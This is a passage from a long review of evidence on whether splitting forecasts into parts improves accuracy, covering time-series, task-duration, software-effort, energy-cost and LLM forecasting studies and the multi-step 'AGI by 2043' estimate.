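Suppose an ice cream maker's underlying sales were 500 tubs last July and grow by 10 tubs a month. Warm weather normally adds 200 tubs in July, and a lucky week last year added another 40, for a total of 740. A manager who forecasts next July holistically might add a year's growth of 120 to that total and get 860. If she forecasts each part separately, she adds 120 for growth, 200 for July and nothing for luck to the underlying 500, which gives 820. The holistic forecast is too high because it includes the 40 extra tubs from last year's lucky week.

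Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, tested GRAFFECT, a program that has people forecast a time series one component at a time. The user models the trend on a graph, and the program removes it from the series. The user then models the seasonal pattern in the same way and extrapolates whatever is left, and the program recombines the parts. People forecast significantly more accurately with GRAFFECT than without it. GRAFFECT users also beat single exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, even after the data had been seasonally adjusted.

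Besides splitting the task, GRAFFECT did the subtraction for its users and showed them a cleaner graph after each step. The unaided forecasters had neither the split task nor a good drawing tool, so the gain reflects the combined effect of both.

Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005), in *Forecasting support systems for the incorporation of event information*, studied forecasts of time series disturbed by special events, such as a shop running a promotion in the same month that a rival closes. Forecasters were more accurate when they had to estimate the effect of each event separately than when they estimated the combined effect. The researchers expected the benefit to be greatest when forecasters had the most information to deal with, but it was no greater then. This result fits poorly with the usual explanation that splitting works by reducing mental overload, because the benefit should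 then increase with the amount of information.

A later experiment had a less encouraging result. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, asked 230 online workers to review 14-day sales forecasts for food products at Walmart. A statistical program made each forecast by adding a general sales level, a weekly pattern, a yearly pattern and the effects of events such as holidays. One group saw only the finished forecast, a second also saw its components, and a third could change the components directly. All three groups could change the forecast for individual days.

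| What participants could do | Average error relative to the program's own | Standard deviation | Forecasts left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the finished forecast only | 1.07 | 0.36 | 14% |
| See the components | 1.05 | 0.22 | 22% |
| See and change the components | 1.08 | 0.44 | 38% |

All three groups made the forecasts slightly worse on average, and the differences between their averages were not significant. But results varied most in the group that could change components, even though that group left the most forecasts unchanged. One reason is that changing a component alters the forecast for every day that depends on it. Similarly, an error in a compute model's growth rate affects every forecast that depends on that rate.

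The two experiments are compatible. Edmundson's users had to find the trend and the seasonal pattern themselves, and the structure helped them do it. In Feddersen's experiment, the program had already estimated those components, participants had no outside information to add, and many found the controls confusing. Splitting a forecast into components seems to help people extract a pattern from data, but it helps little when a computer has already extracted it.

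How well these findings apply to AI depends on the type of forecast. The forum post's author objects that splitting a time series is very different from multiplying probabilities to forecast a yes-or-no event. Compute models are closer to the time-series case because they add up several growth rates. But Edmundson's users could see each series' whole history, including its repeating seasonal pattern, whereas forecasters have no past arrival of transformative AI to examine.

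### Why listing the steps makes a task look longer

People often expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Kruger and Evans argued in 2004 that one cause is that people neglect the task's parts. They took the idea from support theory, an account of probability judgment in which naming the parts of an event can make it seem more likely. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes one of Kruger and Evans's experiments, in which participants predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed the people they planned to buy gifts for predicted longer times.

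The shoppers still gave one overall figure, so this tests a reminder rather than a full decomposed forecast. The list presumably works by reminding people of steps they would have missed. If so, its effect should depend on which steps it contains.

Hadjichristidis and his co-authors found that naming some of a task's steps can lengthen or shorten time estimates, depending on which steps are named. They asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. Students whose instructions mentioned italics and boldface, which are quick to add, gave shorter estimates than students whose instructions mentioned no steps. Those whose instructions mentioned special phonetic characters, which are slow to add, gave the longest estimates. In another experiment, students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date after jogging. Naming an early step,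 taking off the jogging clothes, produced longer estimates than naming a late one, putting on the chosen outfit. Naming steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

So a list can raise or lower an estimate, and whoever writes it has some control over the result. This is a problem for anyone who gives experts a list of the obstacles between current AI and some milestone. A list of slow, unfamiliar obstacles would probably produce later dates than a list of quick ones, even if both were accurate but incomplete.

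In a full decomposed forecast, the forecaster also estimates how long each step will take and adds up the times. This tends to lengthen estimates even when nobody has forgotten anything, because people tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Splitting a long task therefore replaces one estimate that is likely to be too low with several that are likely to be too high.

Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, found both errors in the same people. Their 381 participants listened to a song and a news report and filled in a questionnaire, without knowing they would be asked about time. They next estimated how long each part had lasted, and then immediately how long the whole study had taken. On average, the sum of the parts was roughly 19% too high and the estimate of the whole was roughly 15% too low. The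 whole also included time spent reading instructions, so it should have been longer than the sum. The participants were remembering durations rather than forecasting them, but people make similar errors in both.

The first estimate also affected the later ones. People tended to overestimate the news report, and those who judged it first gave longer estimates for the questionnaire and the whole study. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants the true length of the first of several short films. This shifted the pattern of bias in the remaining estimates but didn't make them all more accurate. The result suggests that looking up one component won't necessarily improve a forecaster's guesses about the others.

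Longer estimates are more accurate only if the original ones were too short. Roy and colleagues review earlier experiments that compared estimates for a whole set of work with the sum of estimates for its parts. In one, people estimated the time for small office jobs such as delivering letters and proofreading. Their estimates for a set of jobs taken together were 2% and 5% too high in the two groups, and splitting the set increased the errors to 9% and 10%. In another, estimates of the whole were 13% and 26% too low, and splitting reduced the errors to 0% and 8%. Summing raised the estimates both times. A planner who knew that her estimates were usually a fifth too low could get much the same benefit by adding 25% to them.

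The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who estimates how many years each obstacle to an AI milestone will take to overcome. Adding up her estimates will probably give her a later date than she would have named outright. This makes her forecast better if outright dates tend to be too early and worse if they tend to be too late, and she can't determine which from her list of obstacles.

More recent evidence on listing steps is thin and mixed. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to one of two surveys and found that breaking down a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that listing steps lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance events rather than missing knowledge. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate.

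### Estimating the work in a software project

Software developers have to estimate how much work a project will take before they start, so that they can quote a price or plan a team. They call the holistic method "top-down" and the decomposed one "bottom-up". For a bottom-up estimate, they estimate the hours for each activity, such as design, programming and testing, and add them together.

In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) ran two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated their own working times for whole projects and for the subtasks. Estimating by subtask improved accuracy in one experiment but not the other. The students also gave probability distributions, and almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1% at either end of these distributions, where about 2% should have fallen.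 Estimating by subtask did not reduce this overconfidence, but a procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did.

In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen (2004) studied seven teams of professionals from a large consultancy. Each team estimated two real projects from their written specifications, one bottom-up and the other top-down. Project A had taken 1,340 working hours and Project B 766. Four teams split Project A into parts and estimated Project B as a whole, and the other three did the reverse. Bottom-up estimates were off by an average of 23% on Project A and 31% on Project B, compared with 45% and 55% for top-down estimates.

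The results for individual teams are more informative than those averages:

| Team | Error when splitting | Error when estimating the whole | Remembered a similar project and its hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 75% | No |
| 2 | 21% | 25% | No |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | Yes |
| 4 | 12% | 109% | No |
| 5 | 52% | 64% | No |
| 6 | 1% | 60% | No |
| 7 | 40% | 12% | Yes |

Five of the seven teams did better by splitting. The two exceptions were the only teams that could recall both a similar finished project and the hours it took. Teams 4 and 6 each remembered a similar project but not its hours. Jørgensen concludes that accurate top-down estimates seem to require very similar past projects, and recommends estimating bottom-up when there are none. With only seven teams the pattern could be a coincidence, but it is plausible because the hours from a finished project include delays and forgotten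 activities that a list of steps tends to leave out.

Like the other five software teams, a forecaster of transformative AI has no similar finished project to recall. That favours splitting the forecast into parts, but only if she can estimate them. The software teams had designed and programmed many systems before, while nobody has comparable experience with the later steps towards transformative AI.

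Unlike the office workers, these teams did not give longer estimates when they split the work. On Project A, the average estimate was 1,406 hours bottom-up and 1,413 top-down. On Project B, it was 999 bottom-up and 1,191 top-down. (The article prints the last figure as 1,091, but the four estimates in its table average 1,191.) Both methods gave averages that were too high. Jørgensen suggests this was because the projects were smaller than most of the company's work.

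On Project A, splitting reduced the scatter between teams but not their shared bias. Top-down estimates ranged from 540 to 2,200 hours, and bottom-up ones from 1,054 to 1,920. The average of the three top-down estimates was as accurate as the average of the four bottom-up ones, with both about 5% too high. On Project B, all four top-down estimates were too high, so averaging them would not have closed the gap.

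Teams also had about 90 minutes for a bottom-up estimate and 60 for a top-down one. Jørgensen recorded their discussions and found that 49% of the bottom-up discussion was about understanding the project, compared with 31% of the top-down discussion. If the teams divided their time in the same proportions, they spent about 44 minutes on understanding the project when working bottom-up and 19 when working top-down. They also had more practice with the bottom-up method, which their company normally used. Better understanding or greater familiarity could explain much of the difference in accuracy.

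A commenter on the forum post raises the same objection to tests of splitting in general, and the post's author proposes an inexpensive test to address it. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, using a randomly chosen method, and together could finish 70 forecasts in under six hours.

In an earlier study of web developers by Moløkken, bottom-up estimates were more overoptimistic and less accurate than top-down ones, the opposite of Jørgensen's result. But the estimators chose their own method. Three-quarters of those in non-technical roles worked top-down and 90% of those in technical roles worked bottom-up, so the comparison was partly between managers and programmers.

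Jørgensen's teams were no better calibrated when they split the work into parts. They gave a minimum and a maximum number of hours for each project and were, on average, 86% confident that the actual hours would fall between them. With both methods, this happened only 43% of the time. Together with the result from the programming students, this suggests that forecasters can't rely on splitting to produce a well-calibrated range of dates for an AI milestone.

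### Energy costs, and whether data or splitting makes the difference

Forecasts of technology costs are closer still to AI forecasts, since hardware price performance is one component of a compute model. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon (2021) compared expert elicitations with statistical models that extended past trends, for six energy technologies. In the elicitations, specialists had given their own probability distributions for future costs. The researchers made model forecasts from several past starting years and checked both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019.

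The models did better overall, although nearly all the forecasts by either method underestimated how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues therefore provide evidence for using data in place of expert judgment, but not for decomposition, because a trend model need not split the target into parts. The simplest kind fits a line to the logarithm of past costs and extends it. People sometimes take results like this as support for decomposed forecasts anyway, because compute models also use data and formulas.

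Some of their models come closer to a decomposed forecast. They use Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. To predict future costs, a forecaster must also forecast production, and any error in that forecast carries over into the cost forecast. If costs fall by 20% per doubling, for example, three doublings would reduce the cost to 51% of its current level, and five would reduce it to 33%.

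Models don't always beat experts either. Jørgensen found fifteen studies that compared expert estimates of software work with those of formal models. Five favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five found no difference.

Researchers can isolate the effect of splitting a forecast by using data and a formula for both the whole and the parts. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum did this for twelve series, including airline revenues and highway safety, in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*. They were interested in series affected by opposing forces. Road deaths, for example, equal miles driven multiplied by deaths per mile. If traffic grows by 3% a year while deaths per mile fall by 4%, total deaths fall by only about 1% a year, and the total shows little sign of either trend. A forecaster who extrapolates each part can see what would happen if traffic stopped growing.

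They expected splitting a series to help when each part had consistent forces acting on it and was fairly easy to forecast. Across 800 forecasts, looking one to ten years ahead, splitting cut the typical error by more than half for the nine series that fully or partly met these conditions, but made little difference for the other three. The study had no tired or inattentive participants, so extra thinking time can't explain the gain. Even here, splitting still brings in new data, because a forecaster needs figures for traffic as well as deaths.

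The two questions, whether to split and whether to use data, give four kinds of forecast:

| | Target as a whole | Parts estimated and combined |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgment | Specialists state a future cost | Jørgensen's teams add up activities |
| Data and a formula | A model extends the past trend in cost | Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum extrapolate each part |

Comparing forecasts in the same row tests the effect of splitting the question, and comparing those in the same column tests the effect of using data. A compute model belongs mostly in the bottom right and a survey of AI researchers in the top left, so they differ in both respects. The missing comparison is between the compute model and a forecast in the bottom left, which extends a single trend in AI performance, such as the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. If that extrapolation predicted near-term progress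 as well as the compute model did, the model's advantage over a survey would come from its data rather than its structure.

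## Tests on real forecasting questions: superforecaster advice and language models

Many forecasts of AI progress give the probability that something will happen by a given date. Forecasting tournaments use the same format for elections, wars and court cases. The best-known advice on making such forecasts comes from studies of superforecasters, people selected for their record of high accuracy in these tournaments, and it includes splitting the question into parts.

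### Where the advice comes from

Between 2011 and 2015 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which entered volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described the best forecasters in *Superforecasting* (2015), which gives readers ten "commandments". One is to break seemingly intractable problems into tractable sub-problems. *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*, from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, turns this into a procedure of splitting a question into sub-questions, estimating each one independently, and recombining the estimates.

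Tetlock calls this "Fermi-izing", after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to have students estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago from the number of pianos and the hours needed to tune them. In the book's main example, as retold by the business site Commoncog, IARPA asked whether French or Swiss investigators would find elevated levels of polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Most people begin by wondering whether Israel poisoned Arafat, which is a different question. The superforecaster Bill Flack listed several ways the test could come back positive: Israel might have poisoned Arafat, his Palestinian enemies might have, or someone might have contaminated the body later. Each has its own conditions. The first required Israel to have access to polonium, a strong enough motive to take the risk, and a way to deliver the poison.

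Listing several routes helps a forecaster avoid counting only one. But much of the benefit in this example comes from reading the question carefully, which a forecaster could do without putting a number on any of the parts.

The project ran randomised trials of several ways to improve forecasting accuracy. Commoncog reports that one trial tested a training module of about an hour, and that people who took it were about 10% more accurate over the following year than the control group. The module covered how to think about probabilities, where to find them, how to average professional forecasts, and common biases. The other trials put people into teams and grouped the best forecasters together. None of the trials isolated decomposition, so even if the training mentioned it, the 10% improvement can't be attributed to decomposition alone.

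The evidence for the advice is therefore mostly that very good forecasters follow it. These forecasters also scored above average on fluid intelligence, general knowledge and open-mindedness, and they worked in teams with other very good forecasters. Splitting questions into parts may have made them more accurate, or people like them may just tend to do it.

It also isn't clear that superforecasters recombine the parts by any rule. In November 2014, one superforecaster was judging whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production. The forecaster weighed the country's large financial reserves, its need for money to fund social spending, and its limited power over prices, and concluded, "Feels no-ish, 80%." This is a hybrid method, in which the forecaster works through the parts and then judges the whole. The forecaster can discount a bad component, so it need not spoil the answer, but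 nobody else can check how the parts led to the number.

### Doubts about the advice, and some replies

*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* started a discussion of this gap. A commenter pointed to the ten commandments, looked for trials of them, and tentatively concluded that nobody had tested them in a randomised trial. The post also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern Branwen, who both argued that splitting an event into a chain of conditions reliably makes it look less likely than it is.

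Another commenter replied that sports betting strongly supports splitting. To win the football World Cup, a team has to win a series of knockout matches, and the obvious way to estimate its chances is to multiply its chances in each match. This is a fair point, but the path to transformative AI doesn't have steps fixed in advance by rules, as a tournament does, or a record like the thousands of past matches that show how often strong teams beat weak ones.

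Someone else in the discussion suggested that splitting could do harm if the imposed parts don't match how a forecaster would naturally divide the problem, because she may spend her time on them instead of on sub-problems that fit her own approach. One participant thought people should use theory, not statistics, to work out when to split. But the theoretical answer depends on how the errors in the parts correlate, which forecasters rarely know.

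### Telling a language model to split the question

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without an instruction to break it into smaller questions. The model can answer each time without access to its earlier answer, whereas a person would remember theirs.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), including Tetlock and Mellers, tested 38 prompts on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. The questions resolved in December 2024, at least five months after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other 37 added or changed an instruction.

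Three of the prompts had the model split the question. In the event version, it had to name the key events or factors, estimate a probability for each and combine them. In the time version, it divided the period before the deadline into intervals. In the Fermi version, which was looser, it had to name the main components, estimate each and combine the estimates into an answer. The table compares these with the control and three other prompts. The accuracy figures are changes in the Brier score, so a negative number means a more accurate forecast.

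| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a probability (control) | – | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Imagine 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 42.7% | 15.2 points |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 43.5% | 17.2 points |
| Split by time | −0.008 | 43.7% | 16.2 points |
| Split into events | +0.007 | 46.0% | 16.7 points |
| Make a Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 45.6% | 17.2 points |
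| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 points |

In the main analysis, the Bayesian prompt was the only one in this table that differed significantly from the control. It told the model to start from a prior probability and revise it after each new piece of information. The splitting prompts could have had effects too small for the study to detect. Judging by the reported test statistics, the 95% interval for splitting into events runs from an improvement of about 0.004 to a worsening of about 0.018.

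Comparing against the control also favors splitting, because a model that lists and estimates components writes out more reasoning than one that just gives a number. The step-by-step prompt is a better comparison because it asks for reasoning without requiring any particular breakdown. It scored 0.018 better than splitting into events and 0.019 better than the Fermi estimate. The researchers didn't test those differences directly, but the results don't suggest that splitting itself helped.

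The average forecasts offer some evidence on the claim by Yudkowsky and Branwen. If splitting reliably made events look less likely, the event prompt should have lowered the average forecast, but the average rose slightly. Splitting by time did lower it. Across the 37 prompts, accuracy tended to improve when a prompt lowered the average forecast and worsen when a prompt raised it. If the models' forecasts were generally too high, part of each prompt's effect on accuracy may come from raising or lowering the forecasts, regardless of the kind of reasoning involved.

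Splitting questions also had little chance to help here, because the models couldn't search the web and were given only the question. One question asked whether a weather station in Clermont-Ferrand would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. A model without information about that week's weather would also lack the information to answer any sub-questions about it. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The study therefore tests whether structure alone improves forecasts made with very little information, and it seems not to.

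In a follow-up, Schoenegger and colleagues tested longer prompts and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. A prompt listing the ten commandments, including the one about sub-problems, made almost no difference (−0.002). In another prompt, written by superforecasters, the model had to give its odds, think of two or three statements that would change them if true, give new odds under each, and then settle on a final figure. This prompt made forecasts significantly worse (+0.023).

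That procedure resembles the law of total probability, but the model estimates only how likely the event is if a statement is true, not how likely the statement is or how likely the event is if the statement is false. A model that lists mostly developments that favour the event will produce high conditional probabilities, and its final forecast may drift towards them. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while the reported averages for whole models lay between 41.5% and 44.8%. The higher average fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

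### Sub-questions with their own research

Splitting a question is more likely to help models that can search the web, because they can look up information about each part. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested this at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They built a system that wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a NATO member would shoot down a Russian drone, and randomly picked 500 for the test.

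In the baseline, OpenAI's GPT-5 researched each question on the web, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the research and gave a probability. In the other method, an agent wrote three to five sub-questions, GPT-5 researched and forecast each one, and Gemini 3 Pro then received the sub-forecasts and extra research along with the original material. The Brier score improved from 0.141 in the baseline to 0.132 with sub-questions. When the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, the method with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of samples. They call the improvement significant, though it falls just short of the usual 95% standard.

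Gemini 3 Pro's instructions were to use the sub-forecasts if they seemed helpful, but to "be careful not to anchor to them too much". It did not multiply them or combine them by any other rule. This approach is the superforecasters' hybrid method, so the result isn't evidence for multiplying a chain of probabilities or running a compute model.

The arm with sub-questions also had several times as much research, most of it done two days later than the baseline's, when there was more news to find. Bosse and colleagues disclose this. They wanted to test whether extra effort improves forecasts on their questions, and sub-questions were a way to add effort, so for their purpose it doesn't matter whether the gain came from the splitting or the additional work. To separate the two, they would have needed a third arm that ran the same number of searches on the original question on the same day as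 the sub-question arm.

The sub-questions may have helped by making the model less overconfident rather than by giving it extra facts. A Brier score improves when forecasts are better calibrated, and also when they more sharply separate the events that happen from those that don't. In the researchers' breakdown of the scores, calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008 with sub-questions, but separation got slightly worse, from 0.091 to 0.083. New information would normally sharpen the separation. These figures are noisy, though. On all 1,499 questions, the method without sub-questions had a calibration error of only 0.013, so the baseline may have scored worse by chance on the 500 questions that the researchers drew.

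### Would asking the same question again do as well?

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran something close to the missing arm. They started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, which searched for news before answering. For each of 1,587 questions, they generated about six related ones. If the original asked whether a candidate would win by at least 1%, a related one might ask about 5%. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for the whole group and revise the forecasts together.

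This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%. When the researchers replaced the related questions with ten separate answers to the original question, the score fell by 8.9%, which was not significantly different. Averaging ten answers, with no trained model, lowered it by 6.6%. Bosse and colleagues gained about 6% from sub-questions, so repetition alone might have produced most or all of that gain, although the two studies used different models and questions.

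Showing the model the reasoning behind each forecast mattered more. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning and left only the probabilities, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Using a formula to adjust the probabilities just enough to make them consistent gave a 2.8% improvement. Here the useful information was in the arguments and evidence, which a formula that takes only probabilities does not use.

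The related questions were mostly opposites, alternatives and different thresholds for the same event. None was about a cause of the outcome or a step towards it, so researching them probably produced much the same evidence as researching the original question. A sub-question about a cause could lead to new evidence, such as the state of a court case on which a merger depends. The result is evidence against the idea that any set of extra questions improves a forecast, but well-chosen questions about causes may still help.

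### A case where a formula beat free judgment

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for strict structure. Its agent, AuditForecast, first looks for a quantitative model that suits the question, fetches the data the model needs and computes a base probability in code. It then lists factors that the model leaves out, such as a ceasefire that might lift the stock market, and gives each a multiplier to apply to the odds (the probability of yes divided by the probability of no).

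If the base probability is 40%, the odds are 0.67. A favourable factor of 1.5 raises the odds to 1.0, and an unfavourable factor of 0.8 then lowers them to 0.8, a probability of 44%. Multiplying the factors is correct only if they are independent given the outcome, so the agent has to merge or drop factors that share a cause.

The researchers compared AuditForecast with an ordinary agent that used the same model, searched the web and chose a probability after discussing the evidence in prose. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, AuditForecast improved the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on the prediction market Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on Kalshi, another prediction market. Extra effort is unlikely to explain the improvement, because in a smaller test on 90 questions AuditForecast was more accurate at every level of reasoning effort and made substantially fewer searches at the medium and high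 levels.

But besides splitting the question, this structure also steers the agent towards data and a suitable statistical model. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross some threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved this only to 0.094. For questions about stock prices, the agent nearly always assumed a standard distribution of price changes and calculated the answer from it. Forecasts of transformative AI lack the tested formulas and plentiful data that finance has for this.

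Cao and colleagues also compared ways of combining the same kind of parts. The odds formula, which gives a decomposed forecast, scored 0.076. Letting the agent weigh the factors freely, which gives a hybrid forecast, scored 0.082. The comparison favours the formula, but 37 events are far too few to settle a difference this small.

Like the Bayesian prompt that did so much harm in the earlier study, AuditForecast's procedure starts from a prior and updates it factor by factor. AuditForecast uses a stronger model, but it also takes its prior from data and does the arithmetic in code, while the older models had to make up both the prior and the updates. *AlphaBet* (2026) makes the same distinction in its instructions for another forecasting agent. They tell the agent never to combine probabilities without code, but also to skip the code when it would have to invent the inputs, because "a guess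 run through a simulation is still a guess".

### Choosing the parts

In all of these tests, a person or a model has to choose the parts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can predict which sub-questions will matter. They had models forecast each of 59 college basketball games and 15 other events many times, and looked for the factual questions on which the forecasts of the same event disagreed. They also asked a model to predict those questions beforehand. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one prediction was free-throw shooting, but the forecasts differed over things like how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

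The predicted and actual lists overlapped less than they did after the researchers shuffled the items between them at random, which means that the two lists differed systematically. It doesn't mean that the predictions were worse than random guesses, since the shuffled lists contained the same items. Also, a question on which forecasts disagree doesn't always decide the outcome. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of breakdowns that a forecaster writes down before studying the problem, as most builders of timeline models have to do at least in part.

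Feedback may improve the choice of factors. In *ForecastCompass*, Chang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a memory of factors that had proved useful or misleading on resolved questions. The agent used this memory to guide its searches and final judgment, and its forecasts became more accurate and better calibrated. The memory also held advice on calibration, so this was not a test of splitting. The method needs many similar questions with known answers.

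### From models to people

Tests on models could make splitting a question look better or worse than it would be for people. Models don't get tired, so these tests leave out a known drawback of splitting, which is that a person who has to research five sub-questions may do each one badly. But the models of 2024 had to combine probabilities in running text, where it is easy to make mistakes that a person with a spreadsheet would avoid. People also know things that aren't on the web. An engineer at a chip company may be able to estimate one component of an AI forecast far better than any model that searches for it.

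Even a holistic forecast may involve some decomposition. Reasoning models such as o1 work through a problem in hidden steps before they answer, and experienced forecasters do much the same without being told to. Telling them to split a question may then change little, or replace a breakdown that suited them with one that doesn't. This could be why the ten commandments had almost no effect on the models, and if so, the effect on superforecasters should be small too. Novices might gain more, as the students did on the almanac questions.

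The largest difference between these tests and forecasts of AI progress is that nearly all the test questions resolved within days or months. For many of them, an agent could also look up the current state of affairs, a past rate or a market price. The gains came when forecasters had something to look up, as they do for chip prices but not for the compute requirement.

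## Multiplying a chain of probabilities: the estimate that AGI by 2043 is under 1% likely

Some AI forecasters split the future into events instead of quantities, and multiply the conditional probabilities of all the events a milestone requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. At the time, Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

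Following the contest's definition, the paper uses "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labour, which it sets at $25 an hour. A system that surpassed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour wouldn't count. Neither would a cheap one that wrote excellent software but couldn't lay bricks. Some of the low estimate comes from this demanding definition, much as the wording of a survey question can change the dates researchers predict.

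### Ten steps that multiply to 0.4%

Each probability in the forecast assumes that the steps above it have succeeded. The last two columns below add 10 or 20 percentage points to every step's probability, capped at 100%.

| Step, by 2043 | Estimate | Product so far | Plus 10 points | Plus 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 50% | 60% |
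| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 26% | 36% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 70% | 80% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 56% | 66% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% | 80% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | 100% | 100% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% | 80% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% | 100% | 100% |
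| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% | 100% | 100% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | | **2.3%** | **7.4%** |

The first five steps alone bring the probability down to 1.1%, so the estimate would be low even if nothing could derail the work. The cost step lowers the estimate most. If low running costs were certain, the estimate would be 2.5%, about six times as high.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that getting above 10% seems to require unreasonably high probabilities, and that even 3% seems unlikely. The table partly supports them, since a reader would have to add about 23 points to every step to reach 10%. But the "under 1%" claim is much more sensitive to small changes. Adding five points to each step pushes the result past 1%, and nobody can judge the chance of cheap, capable robots by 2043 that precisely. Errors of 10 points on every step, in either direction, give a range from 0.03%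 to 2.3%.

For the year 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give 41%. They evidently don't think that transformative AGI is impossible, only that twenty years is very short for so much invention and construction. If the forecast for 2100 used the same ten steps, they would have to average 91%, compared with 58% for 2043. (These are geometric means, the right kind of average for a product.)

### The multiple stage fallacy

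Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of forecast seven years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

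A 2% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting probability might not have been crazy. The 25% for the last two stages is better evidence of a mistake, because it was supposed to apply to a candidate who had already won the first four. Such a candidate is much stronger than the one Silver saw in August 2015, and Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured the weaker candidate throughout.

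A hypothetical example shows how large this error can be. Suppose AI progress over the next twenty years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 26% chance if it is slow. Considered alone, each step has a 58% chance, and multiplying ten of those chances gives 0.4%. But the chance that all ten happen is about 17%, the average of 35% in the fast case and almost zero in the slow case.

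A forecaster who gives each of ten steps a 58% chance and multiplies them goes wrong by ignoring that each success is evidence that progress is fast. If the first step succeeds, the second has a 76% chance. If both succeed, the third has an 85% chance, and from the fifth onwards each step has about a 90% chance if all the earlier ones succeeded.

Yudkowsky adds that people who know they should condition on earlier successes still tend to adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes their estimates less than a real one. A commenter applied this to the blogger Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that a body would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful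 industry, that would also make revival more likely. Searching for such reasons at each of about thirty steps is daunting.

Another problem is that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. For ten steps to multiply to 50%, they have to average 93%. Many forecasters hesitate to go that high, especially if they have read that people are right less often than they expect. Yet matching the market price for Trump's last two stages required probabilities of roughly 90% and 80%. If a forecaster won't use high probabilities, adding stages can push the estimate for anything towards zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add them. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that multi-stage arguments may be more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things together are more likely than one of them alone.

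Finally, forecasters forget alternative routes, and so treat a stage as required when there is a way around it.

### Is it a fallacy at all?

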